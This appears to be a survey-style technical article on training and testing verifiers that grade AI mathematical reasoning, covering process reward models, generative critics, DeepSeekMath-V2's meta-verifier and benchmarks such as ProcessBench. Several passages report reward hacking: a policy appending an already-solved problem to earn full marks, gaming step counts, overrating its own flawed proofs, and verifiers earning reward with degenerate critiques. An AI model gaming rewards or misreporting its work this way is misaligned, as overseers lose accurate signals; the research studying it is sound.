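The resulting verifier scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 63.9 when its training data came from a single check per solution. Giving the checking model the correct answer instead of more attempts led to a score of 66.4. The researchers found that a model that knows the answer tends to pass flawed steps when the solution's final answer is right and reject sound steps when it is wrong. Voting's lead of about one point is too small to show that it beats an answer key, but it suggests that voting can replace one.

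Voting can't remove errors that the checks share. The researchers labelled 788 steps without seeing the machine's labels. Single checks matched their labels on 76% of steps, and the majority vote matched on 89%. If each check had an independent 76% chance of being right on every step, a majority vote of 16 checks would be right about 98% of the time. The actual vote fell short of that because most of the checks make the same mistake on some steps.

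For reinforcement learning, the researchers used a version of the verifier that explains each step before judging it. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, averaged 34.5% on six benchmarks before this training and 47.4% after it. The same training with an answer key as the reward reached 43.9%. Part of this 3.5-point gap comes from two competition exams, on each of which the difference was a single problem out of 30. Training with a verifier that gave no explanations reached 44.1%, although that verifier had scored higher on ProcessBench (67.5, compared with 65.7).

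These results depended on strict format rules. Without them, the policy learned to append an unrelated problem that it had already solved. The verifier graded that problem and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real tests fell to nearly zero. Requiring a single answer with nothing after it prevented this. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the policy broke simple operations into many trivial steps. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy wrote its whole solution as a single step.

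### Training the scorer

With labels in hand, a developer usually starts from a language model that already does mathematics and trains it to predict the label at the end of each step. For a solution with K steps, where y_i is the label of step i and r_i is the predicted probability that the step is good, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} \big[\, y_i \log r_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-r_i) \,\big]$$

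Developers train the step scorer with the standard cross-entropy loss. A score of 0.95 adds 0.05 to the loss if the step is good and 3.0 if it is bad, so training corrects confident mistakes most strongly. Developers usually leave steps after the first error out of the loss.

There are two common ways to produce r_i. Lightman and colleagues have the model predict a special token after each step, which requires no change to its design. Zhang and colleagues replace the model's output layer with a small one that returns a number. With the first method, a single pass over the solution scores every step, so the process reward model takes little compute to run even when collecting its labels took a lot of resources.

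Researchers disagree about whether to train on hard or soft Monte Carlo labels. Luo and colleagues found that step classification was 70.1% accurate with soft labels and 63.3% accurate with hard labels. Wang and colleagues saw no substantial difference. Zhang and colleagues saw little difference on unfiltered data, but hard labels were clearly better after consensus filtering.

The amount of noise may partly explain this. In unfiltered data, one success in eight is a useful sign that the step may be wrong. Once a language model has confirmed where the error is, a low success rate for a correct step mostly shows that the problem is difficult, and training on a soft label leads the scorer to mark that step down. Zhang and colleagues also found that performance fell as they raised the number of successes required to call a step good.

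### Step rewards without step labels

Developers can also train on outcome labels alone and derive step rewards from the result. PRIME, a reinforcement learning method, does this with two language models: a fixed reference model π_ref and a reward model π_φ that starts as a copy of it. For a problem x and a solution y made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the reward is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two models give the solution:

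$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The constant β sets the scale, and y_{<t} is the sequence of tokens before y_t. Training turns r(y) into a probability and fits it to the outcome label with the same cross-entropy loss, applied once per solution. Because the logarithm of a product is a sum, r(y) splits into one term per token, and a step's reward is the sum of its tokens' terms. This reward is positive if the reward model assigns the step a higher probability than the reference model does. PRIME keeps updating the reward model on the policy's latest solutions and combines the step rewards with the outcome reward, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

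In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which introduced the formula, adding Wang and colleagues' step labels to the training data brought no further improvement. This may be because those labels come from the same kind of answer key and so add little information.

*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) objects that training fits only the total for a complete solution, but the developer then uses the partial sums. With limited data, a good fit to the totals doesn't guarantee that the partial sums are accurate. Zhang and colleagues tested two verifiers that used this approach, and both scored about 31 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for human labels. Even with a perfect fit, the partial sums would forecast the outcome label, which is "right" for the solution with the lost root, so the method would share the blind spot of Monte Carlo labels.

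*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) lists half a dozen other ways to avoid step labels, including copying the outcome label to the steps and having a model evaluate its own reasoning.

### One score for the whole solution

To choose between solutions, a developer has to combine each solution's step scores into one number. Suppose a solution's four steps score 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.90.

| Rule | Score | What the rule assumes |
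|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.31 | Each score is the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | 0.40 | A solution is only as good as its weakest step |
| Last | 0.90 | Each score forecasts the final answer from everything so far, so the latest forecast is the best informed |

Multiplying the step scores penalises long solutions. Taking the minimum score avoids this but ignores how many other steps are doubtful. With human labels, the choice makes little difference. Lightman and colleagues' verifier picked a correct answer for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum.

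Monte Carlo scores are forecasts, and Zhang and colleagues argue that multiplying them counts the same uncertainty several times. They report that the last score works best for verifiers trained on Monte Carlo labels, while the product or minimum works better for those trained on labels from people or language models. Their detailed results only partly support the claim about the last score. When four verifiers trained with Wang and colleagues' method were used to choose among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter policy, the last score gave the best average for only one of them.

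Using the last score also risks accepting flawed solutions, because a verifier that never trained on steps after an error may score them unreliably. If it gives "the sum is 3" a high score because that step follows from the line before, the solution that divided by x passes under the last-score rule but fails under the product or the minimum.

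## Training a verifier that writes out its critique

A process reward model judges each step in a single pass through the solution, so it cannot redo a calculation or try a counterexample. A generative verifier can do both because it writes a critique before it gives a verdict. Developers train it as they train other language models, by having it imitate good examples or by reinforcement learning. They can easily check its verdicts against a label, but checking its critiques is harder, and a wrong critique can still end in the right verdict.

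### A score from the word "Yes"

A method called GenRM, which Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Generative Verifiers*, turns grading into text generation. The verifier reads a problem x, a solution y and a question I: "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and GenRM uses the probability of "Yes" as the score:

$$r_{\text{direct}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I)$$

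Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones. In a second version, the verifier first writes a rationale v, which checks the solution step by step:

$$r_{\text{CoT}}(x, y) = p_\theta(\text{Yes} \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}}, v, I), \qquad v \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y, I_{\text{CoT}})$$

I_CoT is the instruction "Let's verify step by step." The verifier samples its rationale at random, so two runs on the same solution can give different scores. The researchers usually averaged the score over 32 rationales.

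The direct version did about as well as an ordinary outcome reward model, or slightly better, so the new format adds little by itself. Most of the gain came from the rationale. In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost 10 dollars each, with a 20% discount for buying both, but the solution used 10 dollars as the price of the pair before the discount. An outcome reward model scored this solution 0.999. GenRM recalculated the price of the pair as 16 dollars and scored the solution 0.0015.

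To get rationales for training the second version, the researchers had Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google model, write them and kept those whose verdict matched the label. This filter is weak because a random guess would pass it half the time, so they also showed Gemini another solution that had reached the right answer, which made errors easier to find by comparison. The verifier never saw this reference solution, so it had to learn to find errors without one. Verifiers trained on these rationales did much better than those trained on rationales written without a reference. The researchers also added correct solutions to the training data so that the verifier would learn to solve problems. This helped on every task, although too many solutions made it a worse grader.

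The filter keeps the wrong rationales for the solution that lost a root of x² = 3x. The solution's answer of 3 is right, so the filter discards a rationale that identifies the division by x as an error and ends in "No", and keeps one that misses the error and ends in "Yes".

The main result, a rise from 73% to 93.4% on GSM8K, compares best-of-32 selection with taking a single solution, so it includes gains that any decent verifier would bring. A fairer comparison gives an outcome reward model the same 32 solutions. On abstract algebra questions from the MMLU exam collection, a single solution was right 37.9% of the time, compared with 50.0% when the outcome reward model chose the solution and 53.5% when GenRM did. On elementary mathematics, the two verifiers were only half a point apart. Both had trained only on grade-school problems, so GenRM's advantage was larger on questions further from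 its training data. On the MATH competition problems, GenRM matched the outcome reward model's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer solutions, though it wrote 32 rationales for each solution.

### Better critiques from fewer labels

Developers could soon build verifiers on reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) began by testing such models as verifiers without further training. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the F1 score by three or four points. Many critiques never reached a usable verdict because the model started solving the problem from scratch or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens.

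A short round of training fixed most of this. The reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote critiques of solutions from PRM800K, the public set of human step labels. The researchers kept a critique only if it included a verdict on every step, matched the human label on each one, and stayed under a length limit. They stopped at 1,000 critiques, which used about 8,000 step labels. Training their largest verifier on these took under five hours on one graphics processor.

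On ProcessBench, the resulting verifier, ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 F1 points higher than a process reward model trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels. It also led by 4.5 points on programming problems and by 8 points on physics questions, although the physics test had only 86 questions. The 8,000 labels don't include the training that had already taught the base models to reason. The new critiques probably taught them mainly to finish and to report verdicts in the expected format. The smallest model gained more than 70 points of F1, which would be hard to explain if it had learned all its mathematics from 1,000 examples.

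Khalifa and colleagues also tested a filter like GenRM's, which checks only the final verdict. It kept 128,000 critiques, compared with 65,000 for the step-by-step filter, but the verifier trained on them was clearly worse at guiding a search for solutions. ThinkPRM also has weaknesses. Its scores cluster near 0 and 1, which makes good solutions hard to rank, and once it has rejected one step, it becomes more likely to reject the next.

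ThinkPRM relied on human labels. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, started from Monte Carlo labels and changed how to read them. They compare the success rate of continuations after a step with the success rate before it:

$$P_t = \frac{\text{success rate after step } t}{\text{success rate before step } t}$$

A step is labeled good if P_t, the success rate of continuations after the step divided by the rate before it, is at least 0.8. If 60% of continuations succeed before a step and 30% after it, P_t is 0.5, so the step is labeled bad. Hard Monte Carlo labeling would mark the same step good because some continuations still succeed. Verifiers trained with the 0.8 threshold scored 75.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 73.2 for hard labels. Raising the threshold to 1 lowered the score to 72.3, perhaps because success rates are noisy and a sound step can seem to lower them slightly.

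For each step, a reasoning model then wrote an analysis and a short program to test the step. The researchers ran the program and added its output to the text, and the model continued. When the output contradicted the analysis, the model usually rechecked its reasoning until the two agreed. A consensus filter dropped solutions in which the model's verdict disagreed with the progress label on at least one step. This removed about half of the solutions and left 23,000 training examples.

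Running code added little to the overall result, though it seems well suited to catching the lost root, since a program that solves x² = 3x returns both 0 and 3. A verifier trained on the same data without any written reasoning scored 60.0 on ProcessBench. With a vote across eight critiques of each step, a verifier trained on written analysis alone scored 78.8, and adding code raised that to 80.5.

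A policy can also use a critique to revise its work. Over three rounds of revision, GenPRM's critiques raised the average accuracy of two policies from 45.7% to 51.5%. When the policies revised their solutions using their own critiques, accuracy reached only 46.1%.

### DeepSeekMath-V2 and the invented fault

GenRM and GenPRM both depend on problems with known answers, but a proof has no final answer to look up. In November 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released a model trained to write proofs using a generative verifier's scores. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *DeepSeekMath-V2*.

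They collected 17,503 proof problems from olympiads and similar contests, and had an earlier DeepSeek model write proofs and refine them over several rounds. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof gets 1, one with sound overall logic but minor errors or omitted details gets 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a critical gap gets 0. Citing a published result doesn't excuse the writer from proving it.

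The verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and ends with a score s′. If the experts' score is s, the verifier's reward in reinforcement learning is

$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}}, \qquad R_{\text{score}} = 1 - |s' - s|$$

R_format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise. A verifier that gives 0.5 to a proof the experts scored 0 earns half the reward.

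This formula does not account for the faults that the verifier lists. Suppose the experts gave a proof 0 because it divides by a quantity that may be zero. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if its critique overlooks the division and objects to a correct line elsewhere. The reward therefore does not discourage critiques that are useless for repairing the proof.

DeepSeek's remedy is a *meta-verifier*, a model that judges whether the faults named in a critique are real and whether they justify the score. Experts graded a set of the verifier's critiques, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, and the researchers trained the meta-verifier to predict those grades. Its score then became a third factor in the verifier's reward:

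$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Because the factors multiply, a right score with a critique that the meta-verifier rates 0 now earns nothing.

After DeepSeek added meta-verification to the verifier's training, the meta-verifier's average quality score for critiques of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Because DeepSeek had trained the verifier to raise this score, some of the increase may come from critiques that score higher without being more accurate. The accuracy of the verifier's own scores stayed the same.

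Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide independent evidence in *AdvancedMathBench* that right verdicts often come with wrong reasons. They had experts annotate 888 university-level proofs by AI models and asked other models to grade them. At its highest reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but acceptably explained the error in only 55.1% of the invalid proofs. About a quarter of its correct rejections therefore rested on wrong or incomplete reasons.

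The same researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter verifier with two different rewards. The verifier rejected 67.3% of invalid proofs when the reward depended only on the verdict, and 72.1% when it also depended on the quality of the critique. Here better critiques did seem to lead to better verdicts, but the test set had only 94 proofs, so the difference could be due to chance. Their meta-verifier's task was also easier than that of DeepSeek's, because it could compare each critique with an expert's annotation.

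The choice of training proofs mattered more than the reward. After the researchers added more of the hard, mostly flawed proofs, the verifier rejected too many valid proofs, accepting only 56.8% of them. The researchers then had models repair flawed proofs using the experts' corrections, and added about 1,200 of the repaired proofs as valid examples. The verifier then accepted 81.4% of valid proofs, and its rejection rate for invalid proofs fell by less than three percentage points.

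### Teaching the policy to grade itself

DeepSeek next used the verifier's score as the reward for a policy that writes proofs. When the researchers asked the policy to write a proof and evaluate it in the same response, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They therefore made self-assessment part of the reward. The policy writes a proof Y and then a critique Z of its own proof, which ends in a score s′. The verifier scores the proof as s, and the reward is

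$$R = R_{\text{format}} \cdot \big(0.76\, R_Y + 0.24\, R_Z\big), \qquad R_Y = s, \qquad R_Z = R_{\text{score}}(s', s) \cdot R_{\text{meta}}(Z)$$

The table works out some cases, assuming that the self-critique gets full marks from meta-verification.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Policy's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
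| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

The policy gets a higher reward for admitting that its proof fails than for bluffing, and a much higher one for a correct proof. It therefore does best by looking for faults in its proof and fixing them before it answers. Its instructions include the grading rules and a warning that cheating will be penalized.

As the policy improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek replaced the experts with an automatic procedure that labels each new proof:

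1. The verifier writes many independent critiques of the proof.
2. For every critique that reports a fault, the meta-verification step runs several times, and the critique counts as valid if most of the runs confirm it.
3. If enough valid critiques give the lowest score that any critique gave, that score becomes the label.
4. If no critique's faults survive, the label is 1. The researchers discard any remaining proofs or send them to experts.

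The procedure works because confirming a fault is easier than finding one, and because repeated critiques catch faults that a single one misses. If each critique had an independent one-in-ten chance of finding a subtle fault, 32 critiques would find it at least once about 97% of the time. But if the verifier can't detect some kind of fault, every critique will miss it, and the procedure will label the proof as perfect and train the next verifier on that label.

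The risk is greater because the policy and the verifier are closely related. In each round, DeepSeek started the policy from the newly trained verifier, and from the second round on it started the verifier from a model that combined the skills of both. The verifier is therefore likely to miss the same flaws that the policy misses in its own proofs. The automatic procedure supplied all the labels in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with expert judgment, but they give no rate of agreement.

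### Who graded the results

For the hardest contest problems, DeepSeek kept a pool of candidate proofs, initially 64 per problem, and generated 64 critiques of each proof. The model used these critiques to revise the best proofs for up to 16 rounds, or until one proof passed all 64 checks. The same model wrote and graded the proofs, and mathematicians then marked the highest-scoring ones. Other results in the paper were not marked by humans.

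| Test | Result | Graded by |
|---|---|---|
| International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) 2025 | 5 of 6 problems solved | Experts |
| China Mathematical Olympiad 2024 | 4 of 6 solved, partial credit on another | Experts |
| Putnam 2024, a North American undergraduate contest | 118 of 120 points; the best human score was 90 | Experts |
| IMO-ProofBench, 60 problems | Ahead of Google DeepMind's Deep Think on the basic half, competitive on the advanced half | DeepSeek's experts |
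| 91 in-house contest problems | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in every category | Its own verifier |
| IMO 2024 shortlist, 31 problems | Proofs improved with repeated revision | Its own verifier |

The last two rows are weak evidence because DeepSeek had trained its policy to score well with this verifier, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such training. The expert marks are much stronger evidence, and they also help in judging the verifier. On the problems the model fully solved, its proof had passed all 64 checks, and on the others it typically pointed out real faults in its own proof. However, the three contests contain only 24 problems, all of a kind that people have set and solved for decades.

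AI mathematics has since moved from contests to research. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's hundreds of manuscripts, more than half of them without Lean code, appeared within about a year of DeepSeek's release. *LeanPRM*, from October 2026, calls checking long AI-written proofs a growing bottleneck. Learned graders have improved less than the models that write the proofs. In tests by Kong and colleagues, from July 2026, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the best grading score, 65.1, on a measure that balances accuracy on valid and invalid proofs and requires an acceptable critique. GPT-5.5 graded almost as well and was clearly better at writing proofs. The researchers' own trained verifier accepted GPT-5.5's proofs for 64.5% of undergraduate problems and 48.9% of doctoral-exam-level problems.

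### Rewarding only the verdict

Meta-verification needs experts to grade critiques. Rewarding only the verdict avoids that work, but when Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried it on about 20,000 proofs in *ProofVerifier*, they found that training could collapse. A guess at a yes-or-no verdict is right half the time, so a critique full of repeated phrases or abrupt conclusions often earns the full reward, and training then makes such critiques more common. In the collapses the researchers inspected, severe degradation often followed within five to ten training steps of the first visible oddities.

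Their main remedy is a second language model that checks critiques for garbled, looping or unsupported text but doesn't judge the mathematics. A critique that it flags receives no reward, even if its verdict is correct.

A quieter problem came from the length of the critiques. Group Relative Policy Optimization gives every response in a group the same total weight, so each token of a short response counts for more. Early in training the verifier accepted most proofs, and its acceptances were short because it had no fault to explain. Lucky acceptances therefore got the strongest reinforcement. Giving every token equal weight caused the opposite trouble, and the critiques grew long and repetitive. The researchers settled on a mixture. For a group of G responses, where |o_i| is the length of response i, each token in that response gets the weight

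$$w_i = \frac{0.6}{G\,|o_i|} + \frac{0.4}{\sum_{j=1}^{G} |o_j|}$$

With both changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. The largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of 238 test proofs correctly, up from 72.5%.

A developer who has step labels can reward more than the verdict. The verifier in *LeanPRM* writes its reasoning, labels each step and then gives an overall verdict. For a proof with an error, its reward is

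$$r = 0.7\, R_c R_i + 0.3 \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{verdict is right}]$$

R_c is the share of correct steps that the verifier labels correct, and R_i is the share of incorrect steps that it labels incorrect. In a six-step proof whose last two steps are wrong, a verifier that flags only the last step gets R_c = 1 and R_i = 0.5, for a reward of 0.65. If it passes every step, R_i is zero and its verdict is wrong, so the reward is zero. After training with this reward on labels from Lean, a 4-billion-parameter verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of test proofs, compared with 60.3% after training on human labels from PRM800K. On ProcessBench, the verifier trained on human labels did better, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. Part of the reason may be that Lean rejects a true step that lacks a justification, while ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it makes the solution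 invalid.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, September 2026) trains a verifier without giving it step labels. In its method, TIPS, a model reasons about a solution, labels each step, and predicts whether the final answer is right. The reward is 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise. The model's step labels improved even though the reward doesn't depend on them. Training on only 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, which tests step labeling. That is higher than the score of GenPRM's largest verifier, which has eight times as many parameters, but OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9 without this training.

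Rewarding good predictions probably reinforces careful checking because checking the steps is the best way to predict the outcome. Two control experiments support this. Both used a sibling of that model, tuned to follow instructions rather than to reason at length. TIPS raised this sibling's ProcessBench score from 63.8 to 77.7. When it had to give its labels without reasoning first, training improved its score by only 0.7 points, instead of 13.9. Training it to solve problems instead of grading them lowered its score slightly, from 63.8 to 62.8, so better mathematics alone doesn't explain the gain.

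Fan and colleagues also offer a theorem. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R the model's internal state before it starts writing. If the model predicts the outcome wrongly with probability P_e, then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information that the reasoning carries about the step labels. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, minus the uncertainty due to wrong predictions, minus the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if every step label were known. The method should therefore fail when a model can guess the outcome without reasoning, or when the soundness of the steps doesn't determine the outcome, because the reasoning then needn't contain any information about the steps.

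The theorem explains much less about the size of the gain. An outcome is either correct or incorrect, so the right side can't exceed one bit. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or establishing that there is none, means choosing among eleven possibilities, which can take up to 3.5 bits. The theorem therefore can't guarantee that a verifier trained this way will locate errors. In one experiment, an older 7-billion-parameter model kept getting better at predicting outcomes during training, but its ability to locate errors, as measured by ProcessBench, peaked early and then fell. The researchers suggest stopping when outcome accuracy levels off and responses start to get shorter.

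TIPS seems to contradict ThinkPRM, where training on critiques selected by outcome alone produced a worse verifier. The two papers use different base models and tests, but the training method probably matters too. Filtering by outcome keeps critiques that reached the right verdict by luck, and the model learns to imitate them as much as the careful ones. In reinforcement learning, the model keeps producing new critiques, so a careless way of checking that succeeds on one solution loses reward when it fails on another.

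Like any outcome reward, the one in TIPS doesn't depend on whether the verifier flags the division by x in the solution that lost a root. It also doesn't depend on the verifier's reasons for its step labels. Two doctoral-level annotators examined the verifier's output on 60 ProcessBench solutions. The verifier had found the first error in 47, and its explanation was accurate in 38 of those. In the other nine, it identified the right step but gave a faulty explanation, which is the kind of critique DeepSeek trained its meta-verifier to catch.

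## Testing a verifier before relying on it

Developers test a verifier on solutions whose quality they already know. They can measure how often it finds the first wrong step, how often the solution it picks has the right answer, how many of the solutions it accepts are right, or how often it prefers the worse of two solutions. Two verifiers can score almost the same on one of these measures and very differently on another. Zhang and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team compared an outcome reward model with a process reward model, each with 72 billion parameters. When choosing among eight solutions, the outcome model picked one with the right answer 68.9% of the time, and the process model did so 69.3% of the time. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a verifier can find the first wrong step, the outcome model scored 38.9 and the process model scored 78.3.

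### Finding the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of 3,400 solutions to math problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and people with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the earliest error in each. Three people checked every solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added up to two more and kept the solution only if three people gave the same answer. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, so the benchmark may contain too few of the hardest cases.

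Let a be the share of flawed solutions in which a verifier names exactly the right step, and b the share of correct solutions that it passes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two:

$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

The headline figure is the average F1 over four sources of problems. A verifier that passes everything has a = 0 and b = 1, so its F1 is 0, although the ordinary average of a and b is 0.5.

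The table below compares some published scores. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports those for Gemini and GPT-5.5. GPRM (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a verifier that reads the rest of the solution and its own earlier verdicts before it judges a step.

| Verifier | Year | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, a general model | 2024 | 87.9 |
| The 4-billion-parameter verifier trained with TIPS | 2026 | 85.2 |
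| Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general model, reasoning first | 2026 | 84.4 |
| GPT-5.5, a general model, reasoning first | 2026 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model | 2025 | 78.3 |
| GPRM, 14 billion parameters | 2026 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, a general model | 2024 | 61.9 |
| A 7-billion-parameter process reward model trained on PRM800K | 2024 | 56.5 |

Oddly, o1-mini outscores two much newer and stronger models. The researchers may have used different instructions, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong. For flawed solutions from the hardest source, the first three annotators all agreed only 48% of the time. A strong model could lose points by reporting a real error that the annotators missed. Differences of a few points near the top of the table therefore mean little.

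Similar F1 scores can also come from different behavior. On one set of olympiad problems, Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores of 57.8 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview and 54.6 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. QwQ found the first error in 61% of flawed solutions but passed only 55% of correct ones. Qwen2.5 found the first error in only 39% of flawed solutions but passed 93% of correct ones. A developer who can easily generate more solutions may prefer QwQ, the stricter model, because the correct solutions it rejects are easy to replace.

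On ProcessBench, a verifier fails if it rejects a flawed solution at the wrong step. In an analysis by the GPRM researchers, a verifier that saw only the steps so far found the first error in 49.2% of cases, named a different step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. Showing it the later steps cut the share of misplaced errors to 15.7%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that an early mistake can look plausible until a later step exposes it. Misplacing an error is harmless if the verifier is only used to filter out flawed solutions, but if its step scores serve as rewards, training would penalize the wrong step.

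Accuracy over all steps is usually higher than accuracy at finding the first error. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which covers agents that use tools, the best model labeled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error 65.8% of the time.

A process reward model that returns a number for each step needs a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that gave the best F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) chose it on the MATH part. Both tuned the verifier on some of the data used to score it. Sun and colleagues avoided this on their own benchmark by choosing the cutoff on 40 solutions from each field, which they excluded from the test.

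The LSR-Ben benchmark uses the same task as ProcessBench but covers science and logic. The best process reward model on ProcessBench scored 78.3 on that benchmark but averaged 37.4 on LSR-Ben, while Gemini's score fell from 84.4 to 64.4. In flawed solutions, the four best process reward models missed the first error 53% of the time, compared with 27% for the four best general models. The general models more often flagged a step before the marked error (29% compared with 23%).

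ProcessBench is also limited by the length of its solutions, which average about seven steps. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) leaves it out because newer benchmarks contain much longer reasoning. On one of these, Hard2Verify, the paper reports that the strongest process reward models score between 0.35 and 0.60 on a similar measure, where 1 is perfect.

### Picking the best of several solutions

Best-of-N accuracy measures something developers often want, but it depends heavily on the policy. For the policy Zhang and colleagues used, at least one of eight solutions was right on 74.7% of problems on average, so even a perfect verifier could gain only 8.5 points over majority voting. On grade-school problems it could gain only 1.4 points, which leaves almost no room to tell verifiers apart.

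The measure also favors verifiers that accept bad reasoning, as the comparison of label sources showed. This matters most on hard problems. Among ProcessBench solutions with correct final answers, 3.5% of the solutions to grade-school problems contained a wrong step, compared with 51.8% of the solutions to problems from the hardest source. Zhang and colleagues found that every process reward model they tested except their own two final ones located the error in fewer than half of these flawed solutions on average.

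Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step got the lowest score, because that score largely determines which solution is chosen when the developer multiplies the step scores or takes the minimum. Four of the publicly released models gave the last step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually states the answer, so these models were choosing largely by the answer, as an outcome reward model would. Zhang and colleagues warn that tuning a step scorer only for best-of-N pushes it toward judging by the answer, and they recommend also testing how well it locates errors.

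### Precision when right solutions are rare

Someone who uses a verifier to accept or reject single solutions needs to know its precision, the share of accepted solutions that are right. Precision depends on the verifier and on how many solutions were right to begin with. Let π be the share of all solutions that are right, t the share of right solutions that the verifier accepts (its recall), and f the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. Then

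$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of right solutions and 10% of wrong ones. If 500 of 1,000 solutions are right, it accepts 450 right and 50 wrong, so its precision is 90%. On a much harder set of problems, perhaps only 10 of 1,000 are right. The same verifier then accepts 9 right solutions and 99 wrong ones, for a precision of about 8%. To reach 90% precision on this set, it could accept only about one in a thousand wrong solutions.

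Mahdavi and colleagues found an extreme case of this. They had GPT-5 grade 48 proofs that a weaker model had written for the two hardest problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. All 48 had critical errors, but GPT-5 accepted seven of them, which gave it an accuracy of 85% and a precision of zero. Taking a majority vote over five judgments didn't fix the problem, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution to compare with.

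A verifier's precision also depends heavily on its instructions. On one set of competition proofs, the same 30-billion-parameter judge had a precision of 18%, 23% or 58%, depending on which of three sets of instructions it was given. A reported precision is therefore specific to a combination of model, instructions and mix of solutions.

### Selection error

*Selection error* is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two solutions. If S is the verifier's score, y⁺ the better solution and y⁻ the worse one, it is

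$$\varepsilon = P\big(S(y^-) > S(y^+)\big)$$

Choosing between two solutions at random gives a selection error of 0.5. When one solution is right and the other wrong, selection error equals 1 minus the AUROC, a common measure of ranking, if no scores tie. Selection error needs no cutoff, so it suits a developer who only wants to rank solutions. But a verifier can rank perfectly and still give every wrong solution 0.95, which would make it useless for accepting or rejecting single solutions.

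A verifier with a small selection error can still often pick wrong solutions when right ones are scarce. Suppose the error is 10%, so a right solution outscores a wrong one 90% of the time, and the verifier must find the one right solution among ten. If it scores the nine wrong solutions independently, the right one is guaranteed to score highest only 0.9⁹, or 39%, of the time. The actual figure is usually higher, because a right solution that outscores one wrong solution is more likely to outscore the others.

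Both solutions in a pair should answer the same problem. Otherwise a verifier can lower its selection error by detecting which problems are hard, without judging the solutions.

### Test sets that reward shortcuts

Mahdavi and colleagues showed that such shortcuts can outscore a model that reads the proofs. They tested a rule on the test proofs of the Open Proof Corpus, a large public collection of AI-written proofs with human grades. If the problem contains the word "triangle", the rule calls the proof incorrect. Otherwise, it calls the proof correct if the proof contains a separator line of three hyphens, and incorrect if it doesn't. The rule was right 65.07% of the time, while GPT-4.1 scored 61.4%.

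The rule works because the models often fail at geometry, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, separate their sections with hyphens. A small classifier did even better, scoring 75.34%, almost five points more than Claude Sonnet 4. It received only an embedding of each problem and proof, a list of numbers that summarizes a text.

The human grades have an estimated accuracy of about 90.4%, and the strongest judge that Mahdavi and colleagues tried agreed with them 87.7% of the time. When agreement is this close to the accuracy of the grades, a disagreement may be the human grader's mistake, so the test can no longer show which of two strong judges is better.

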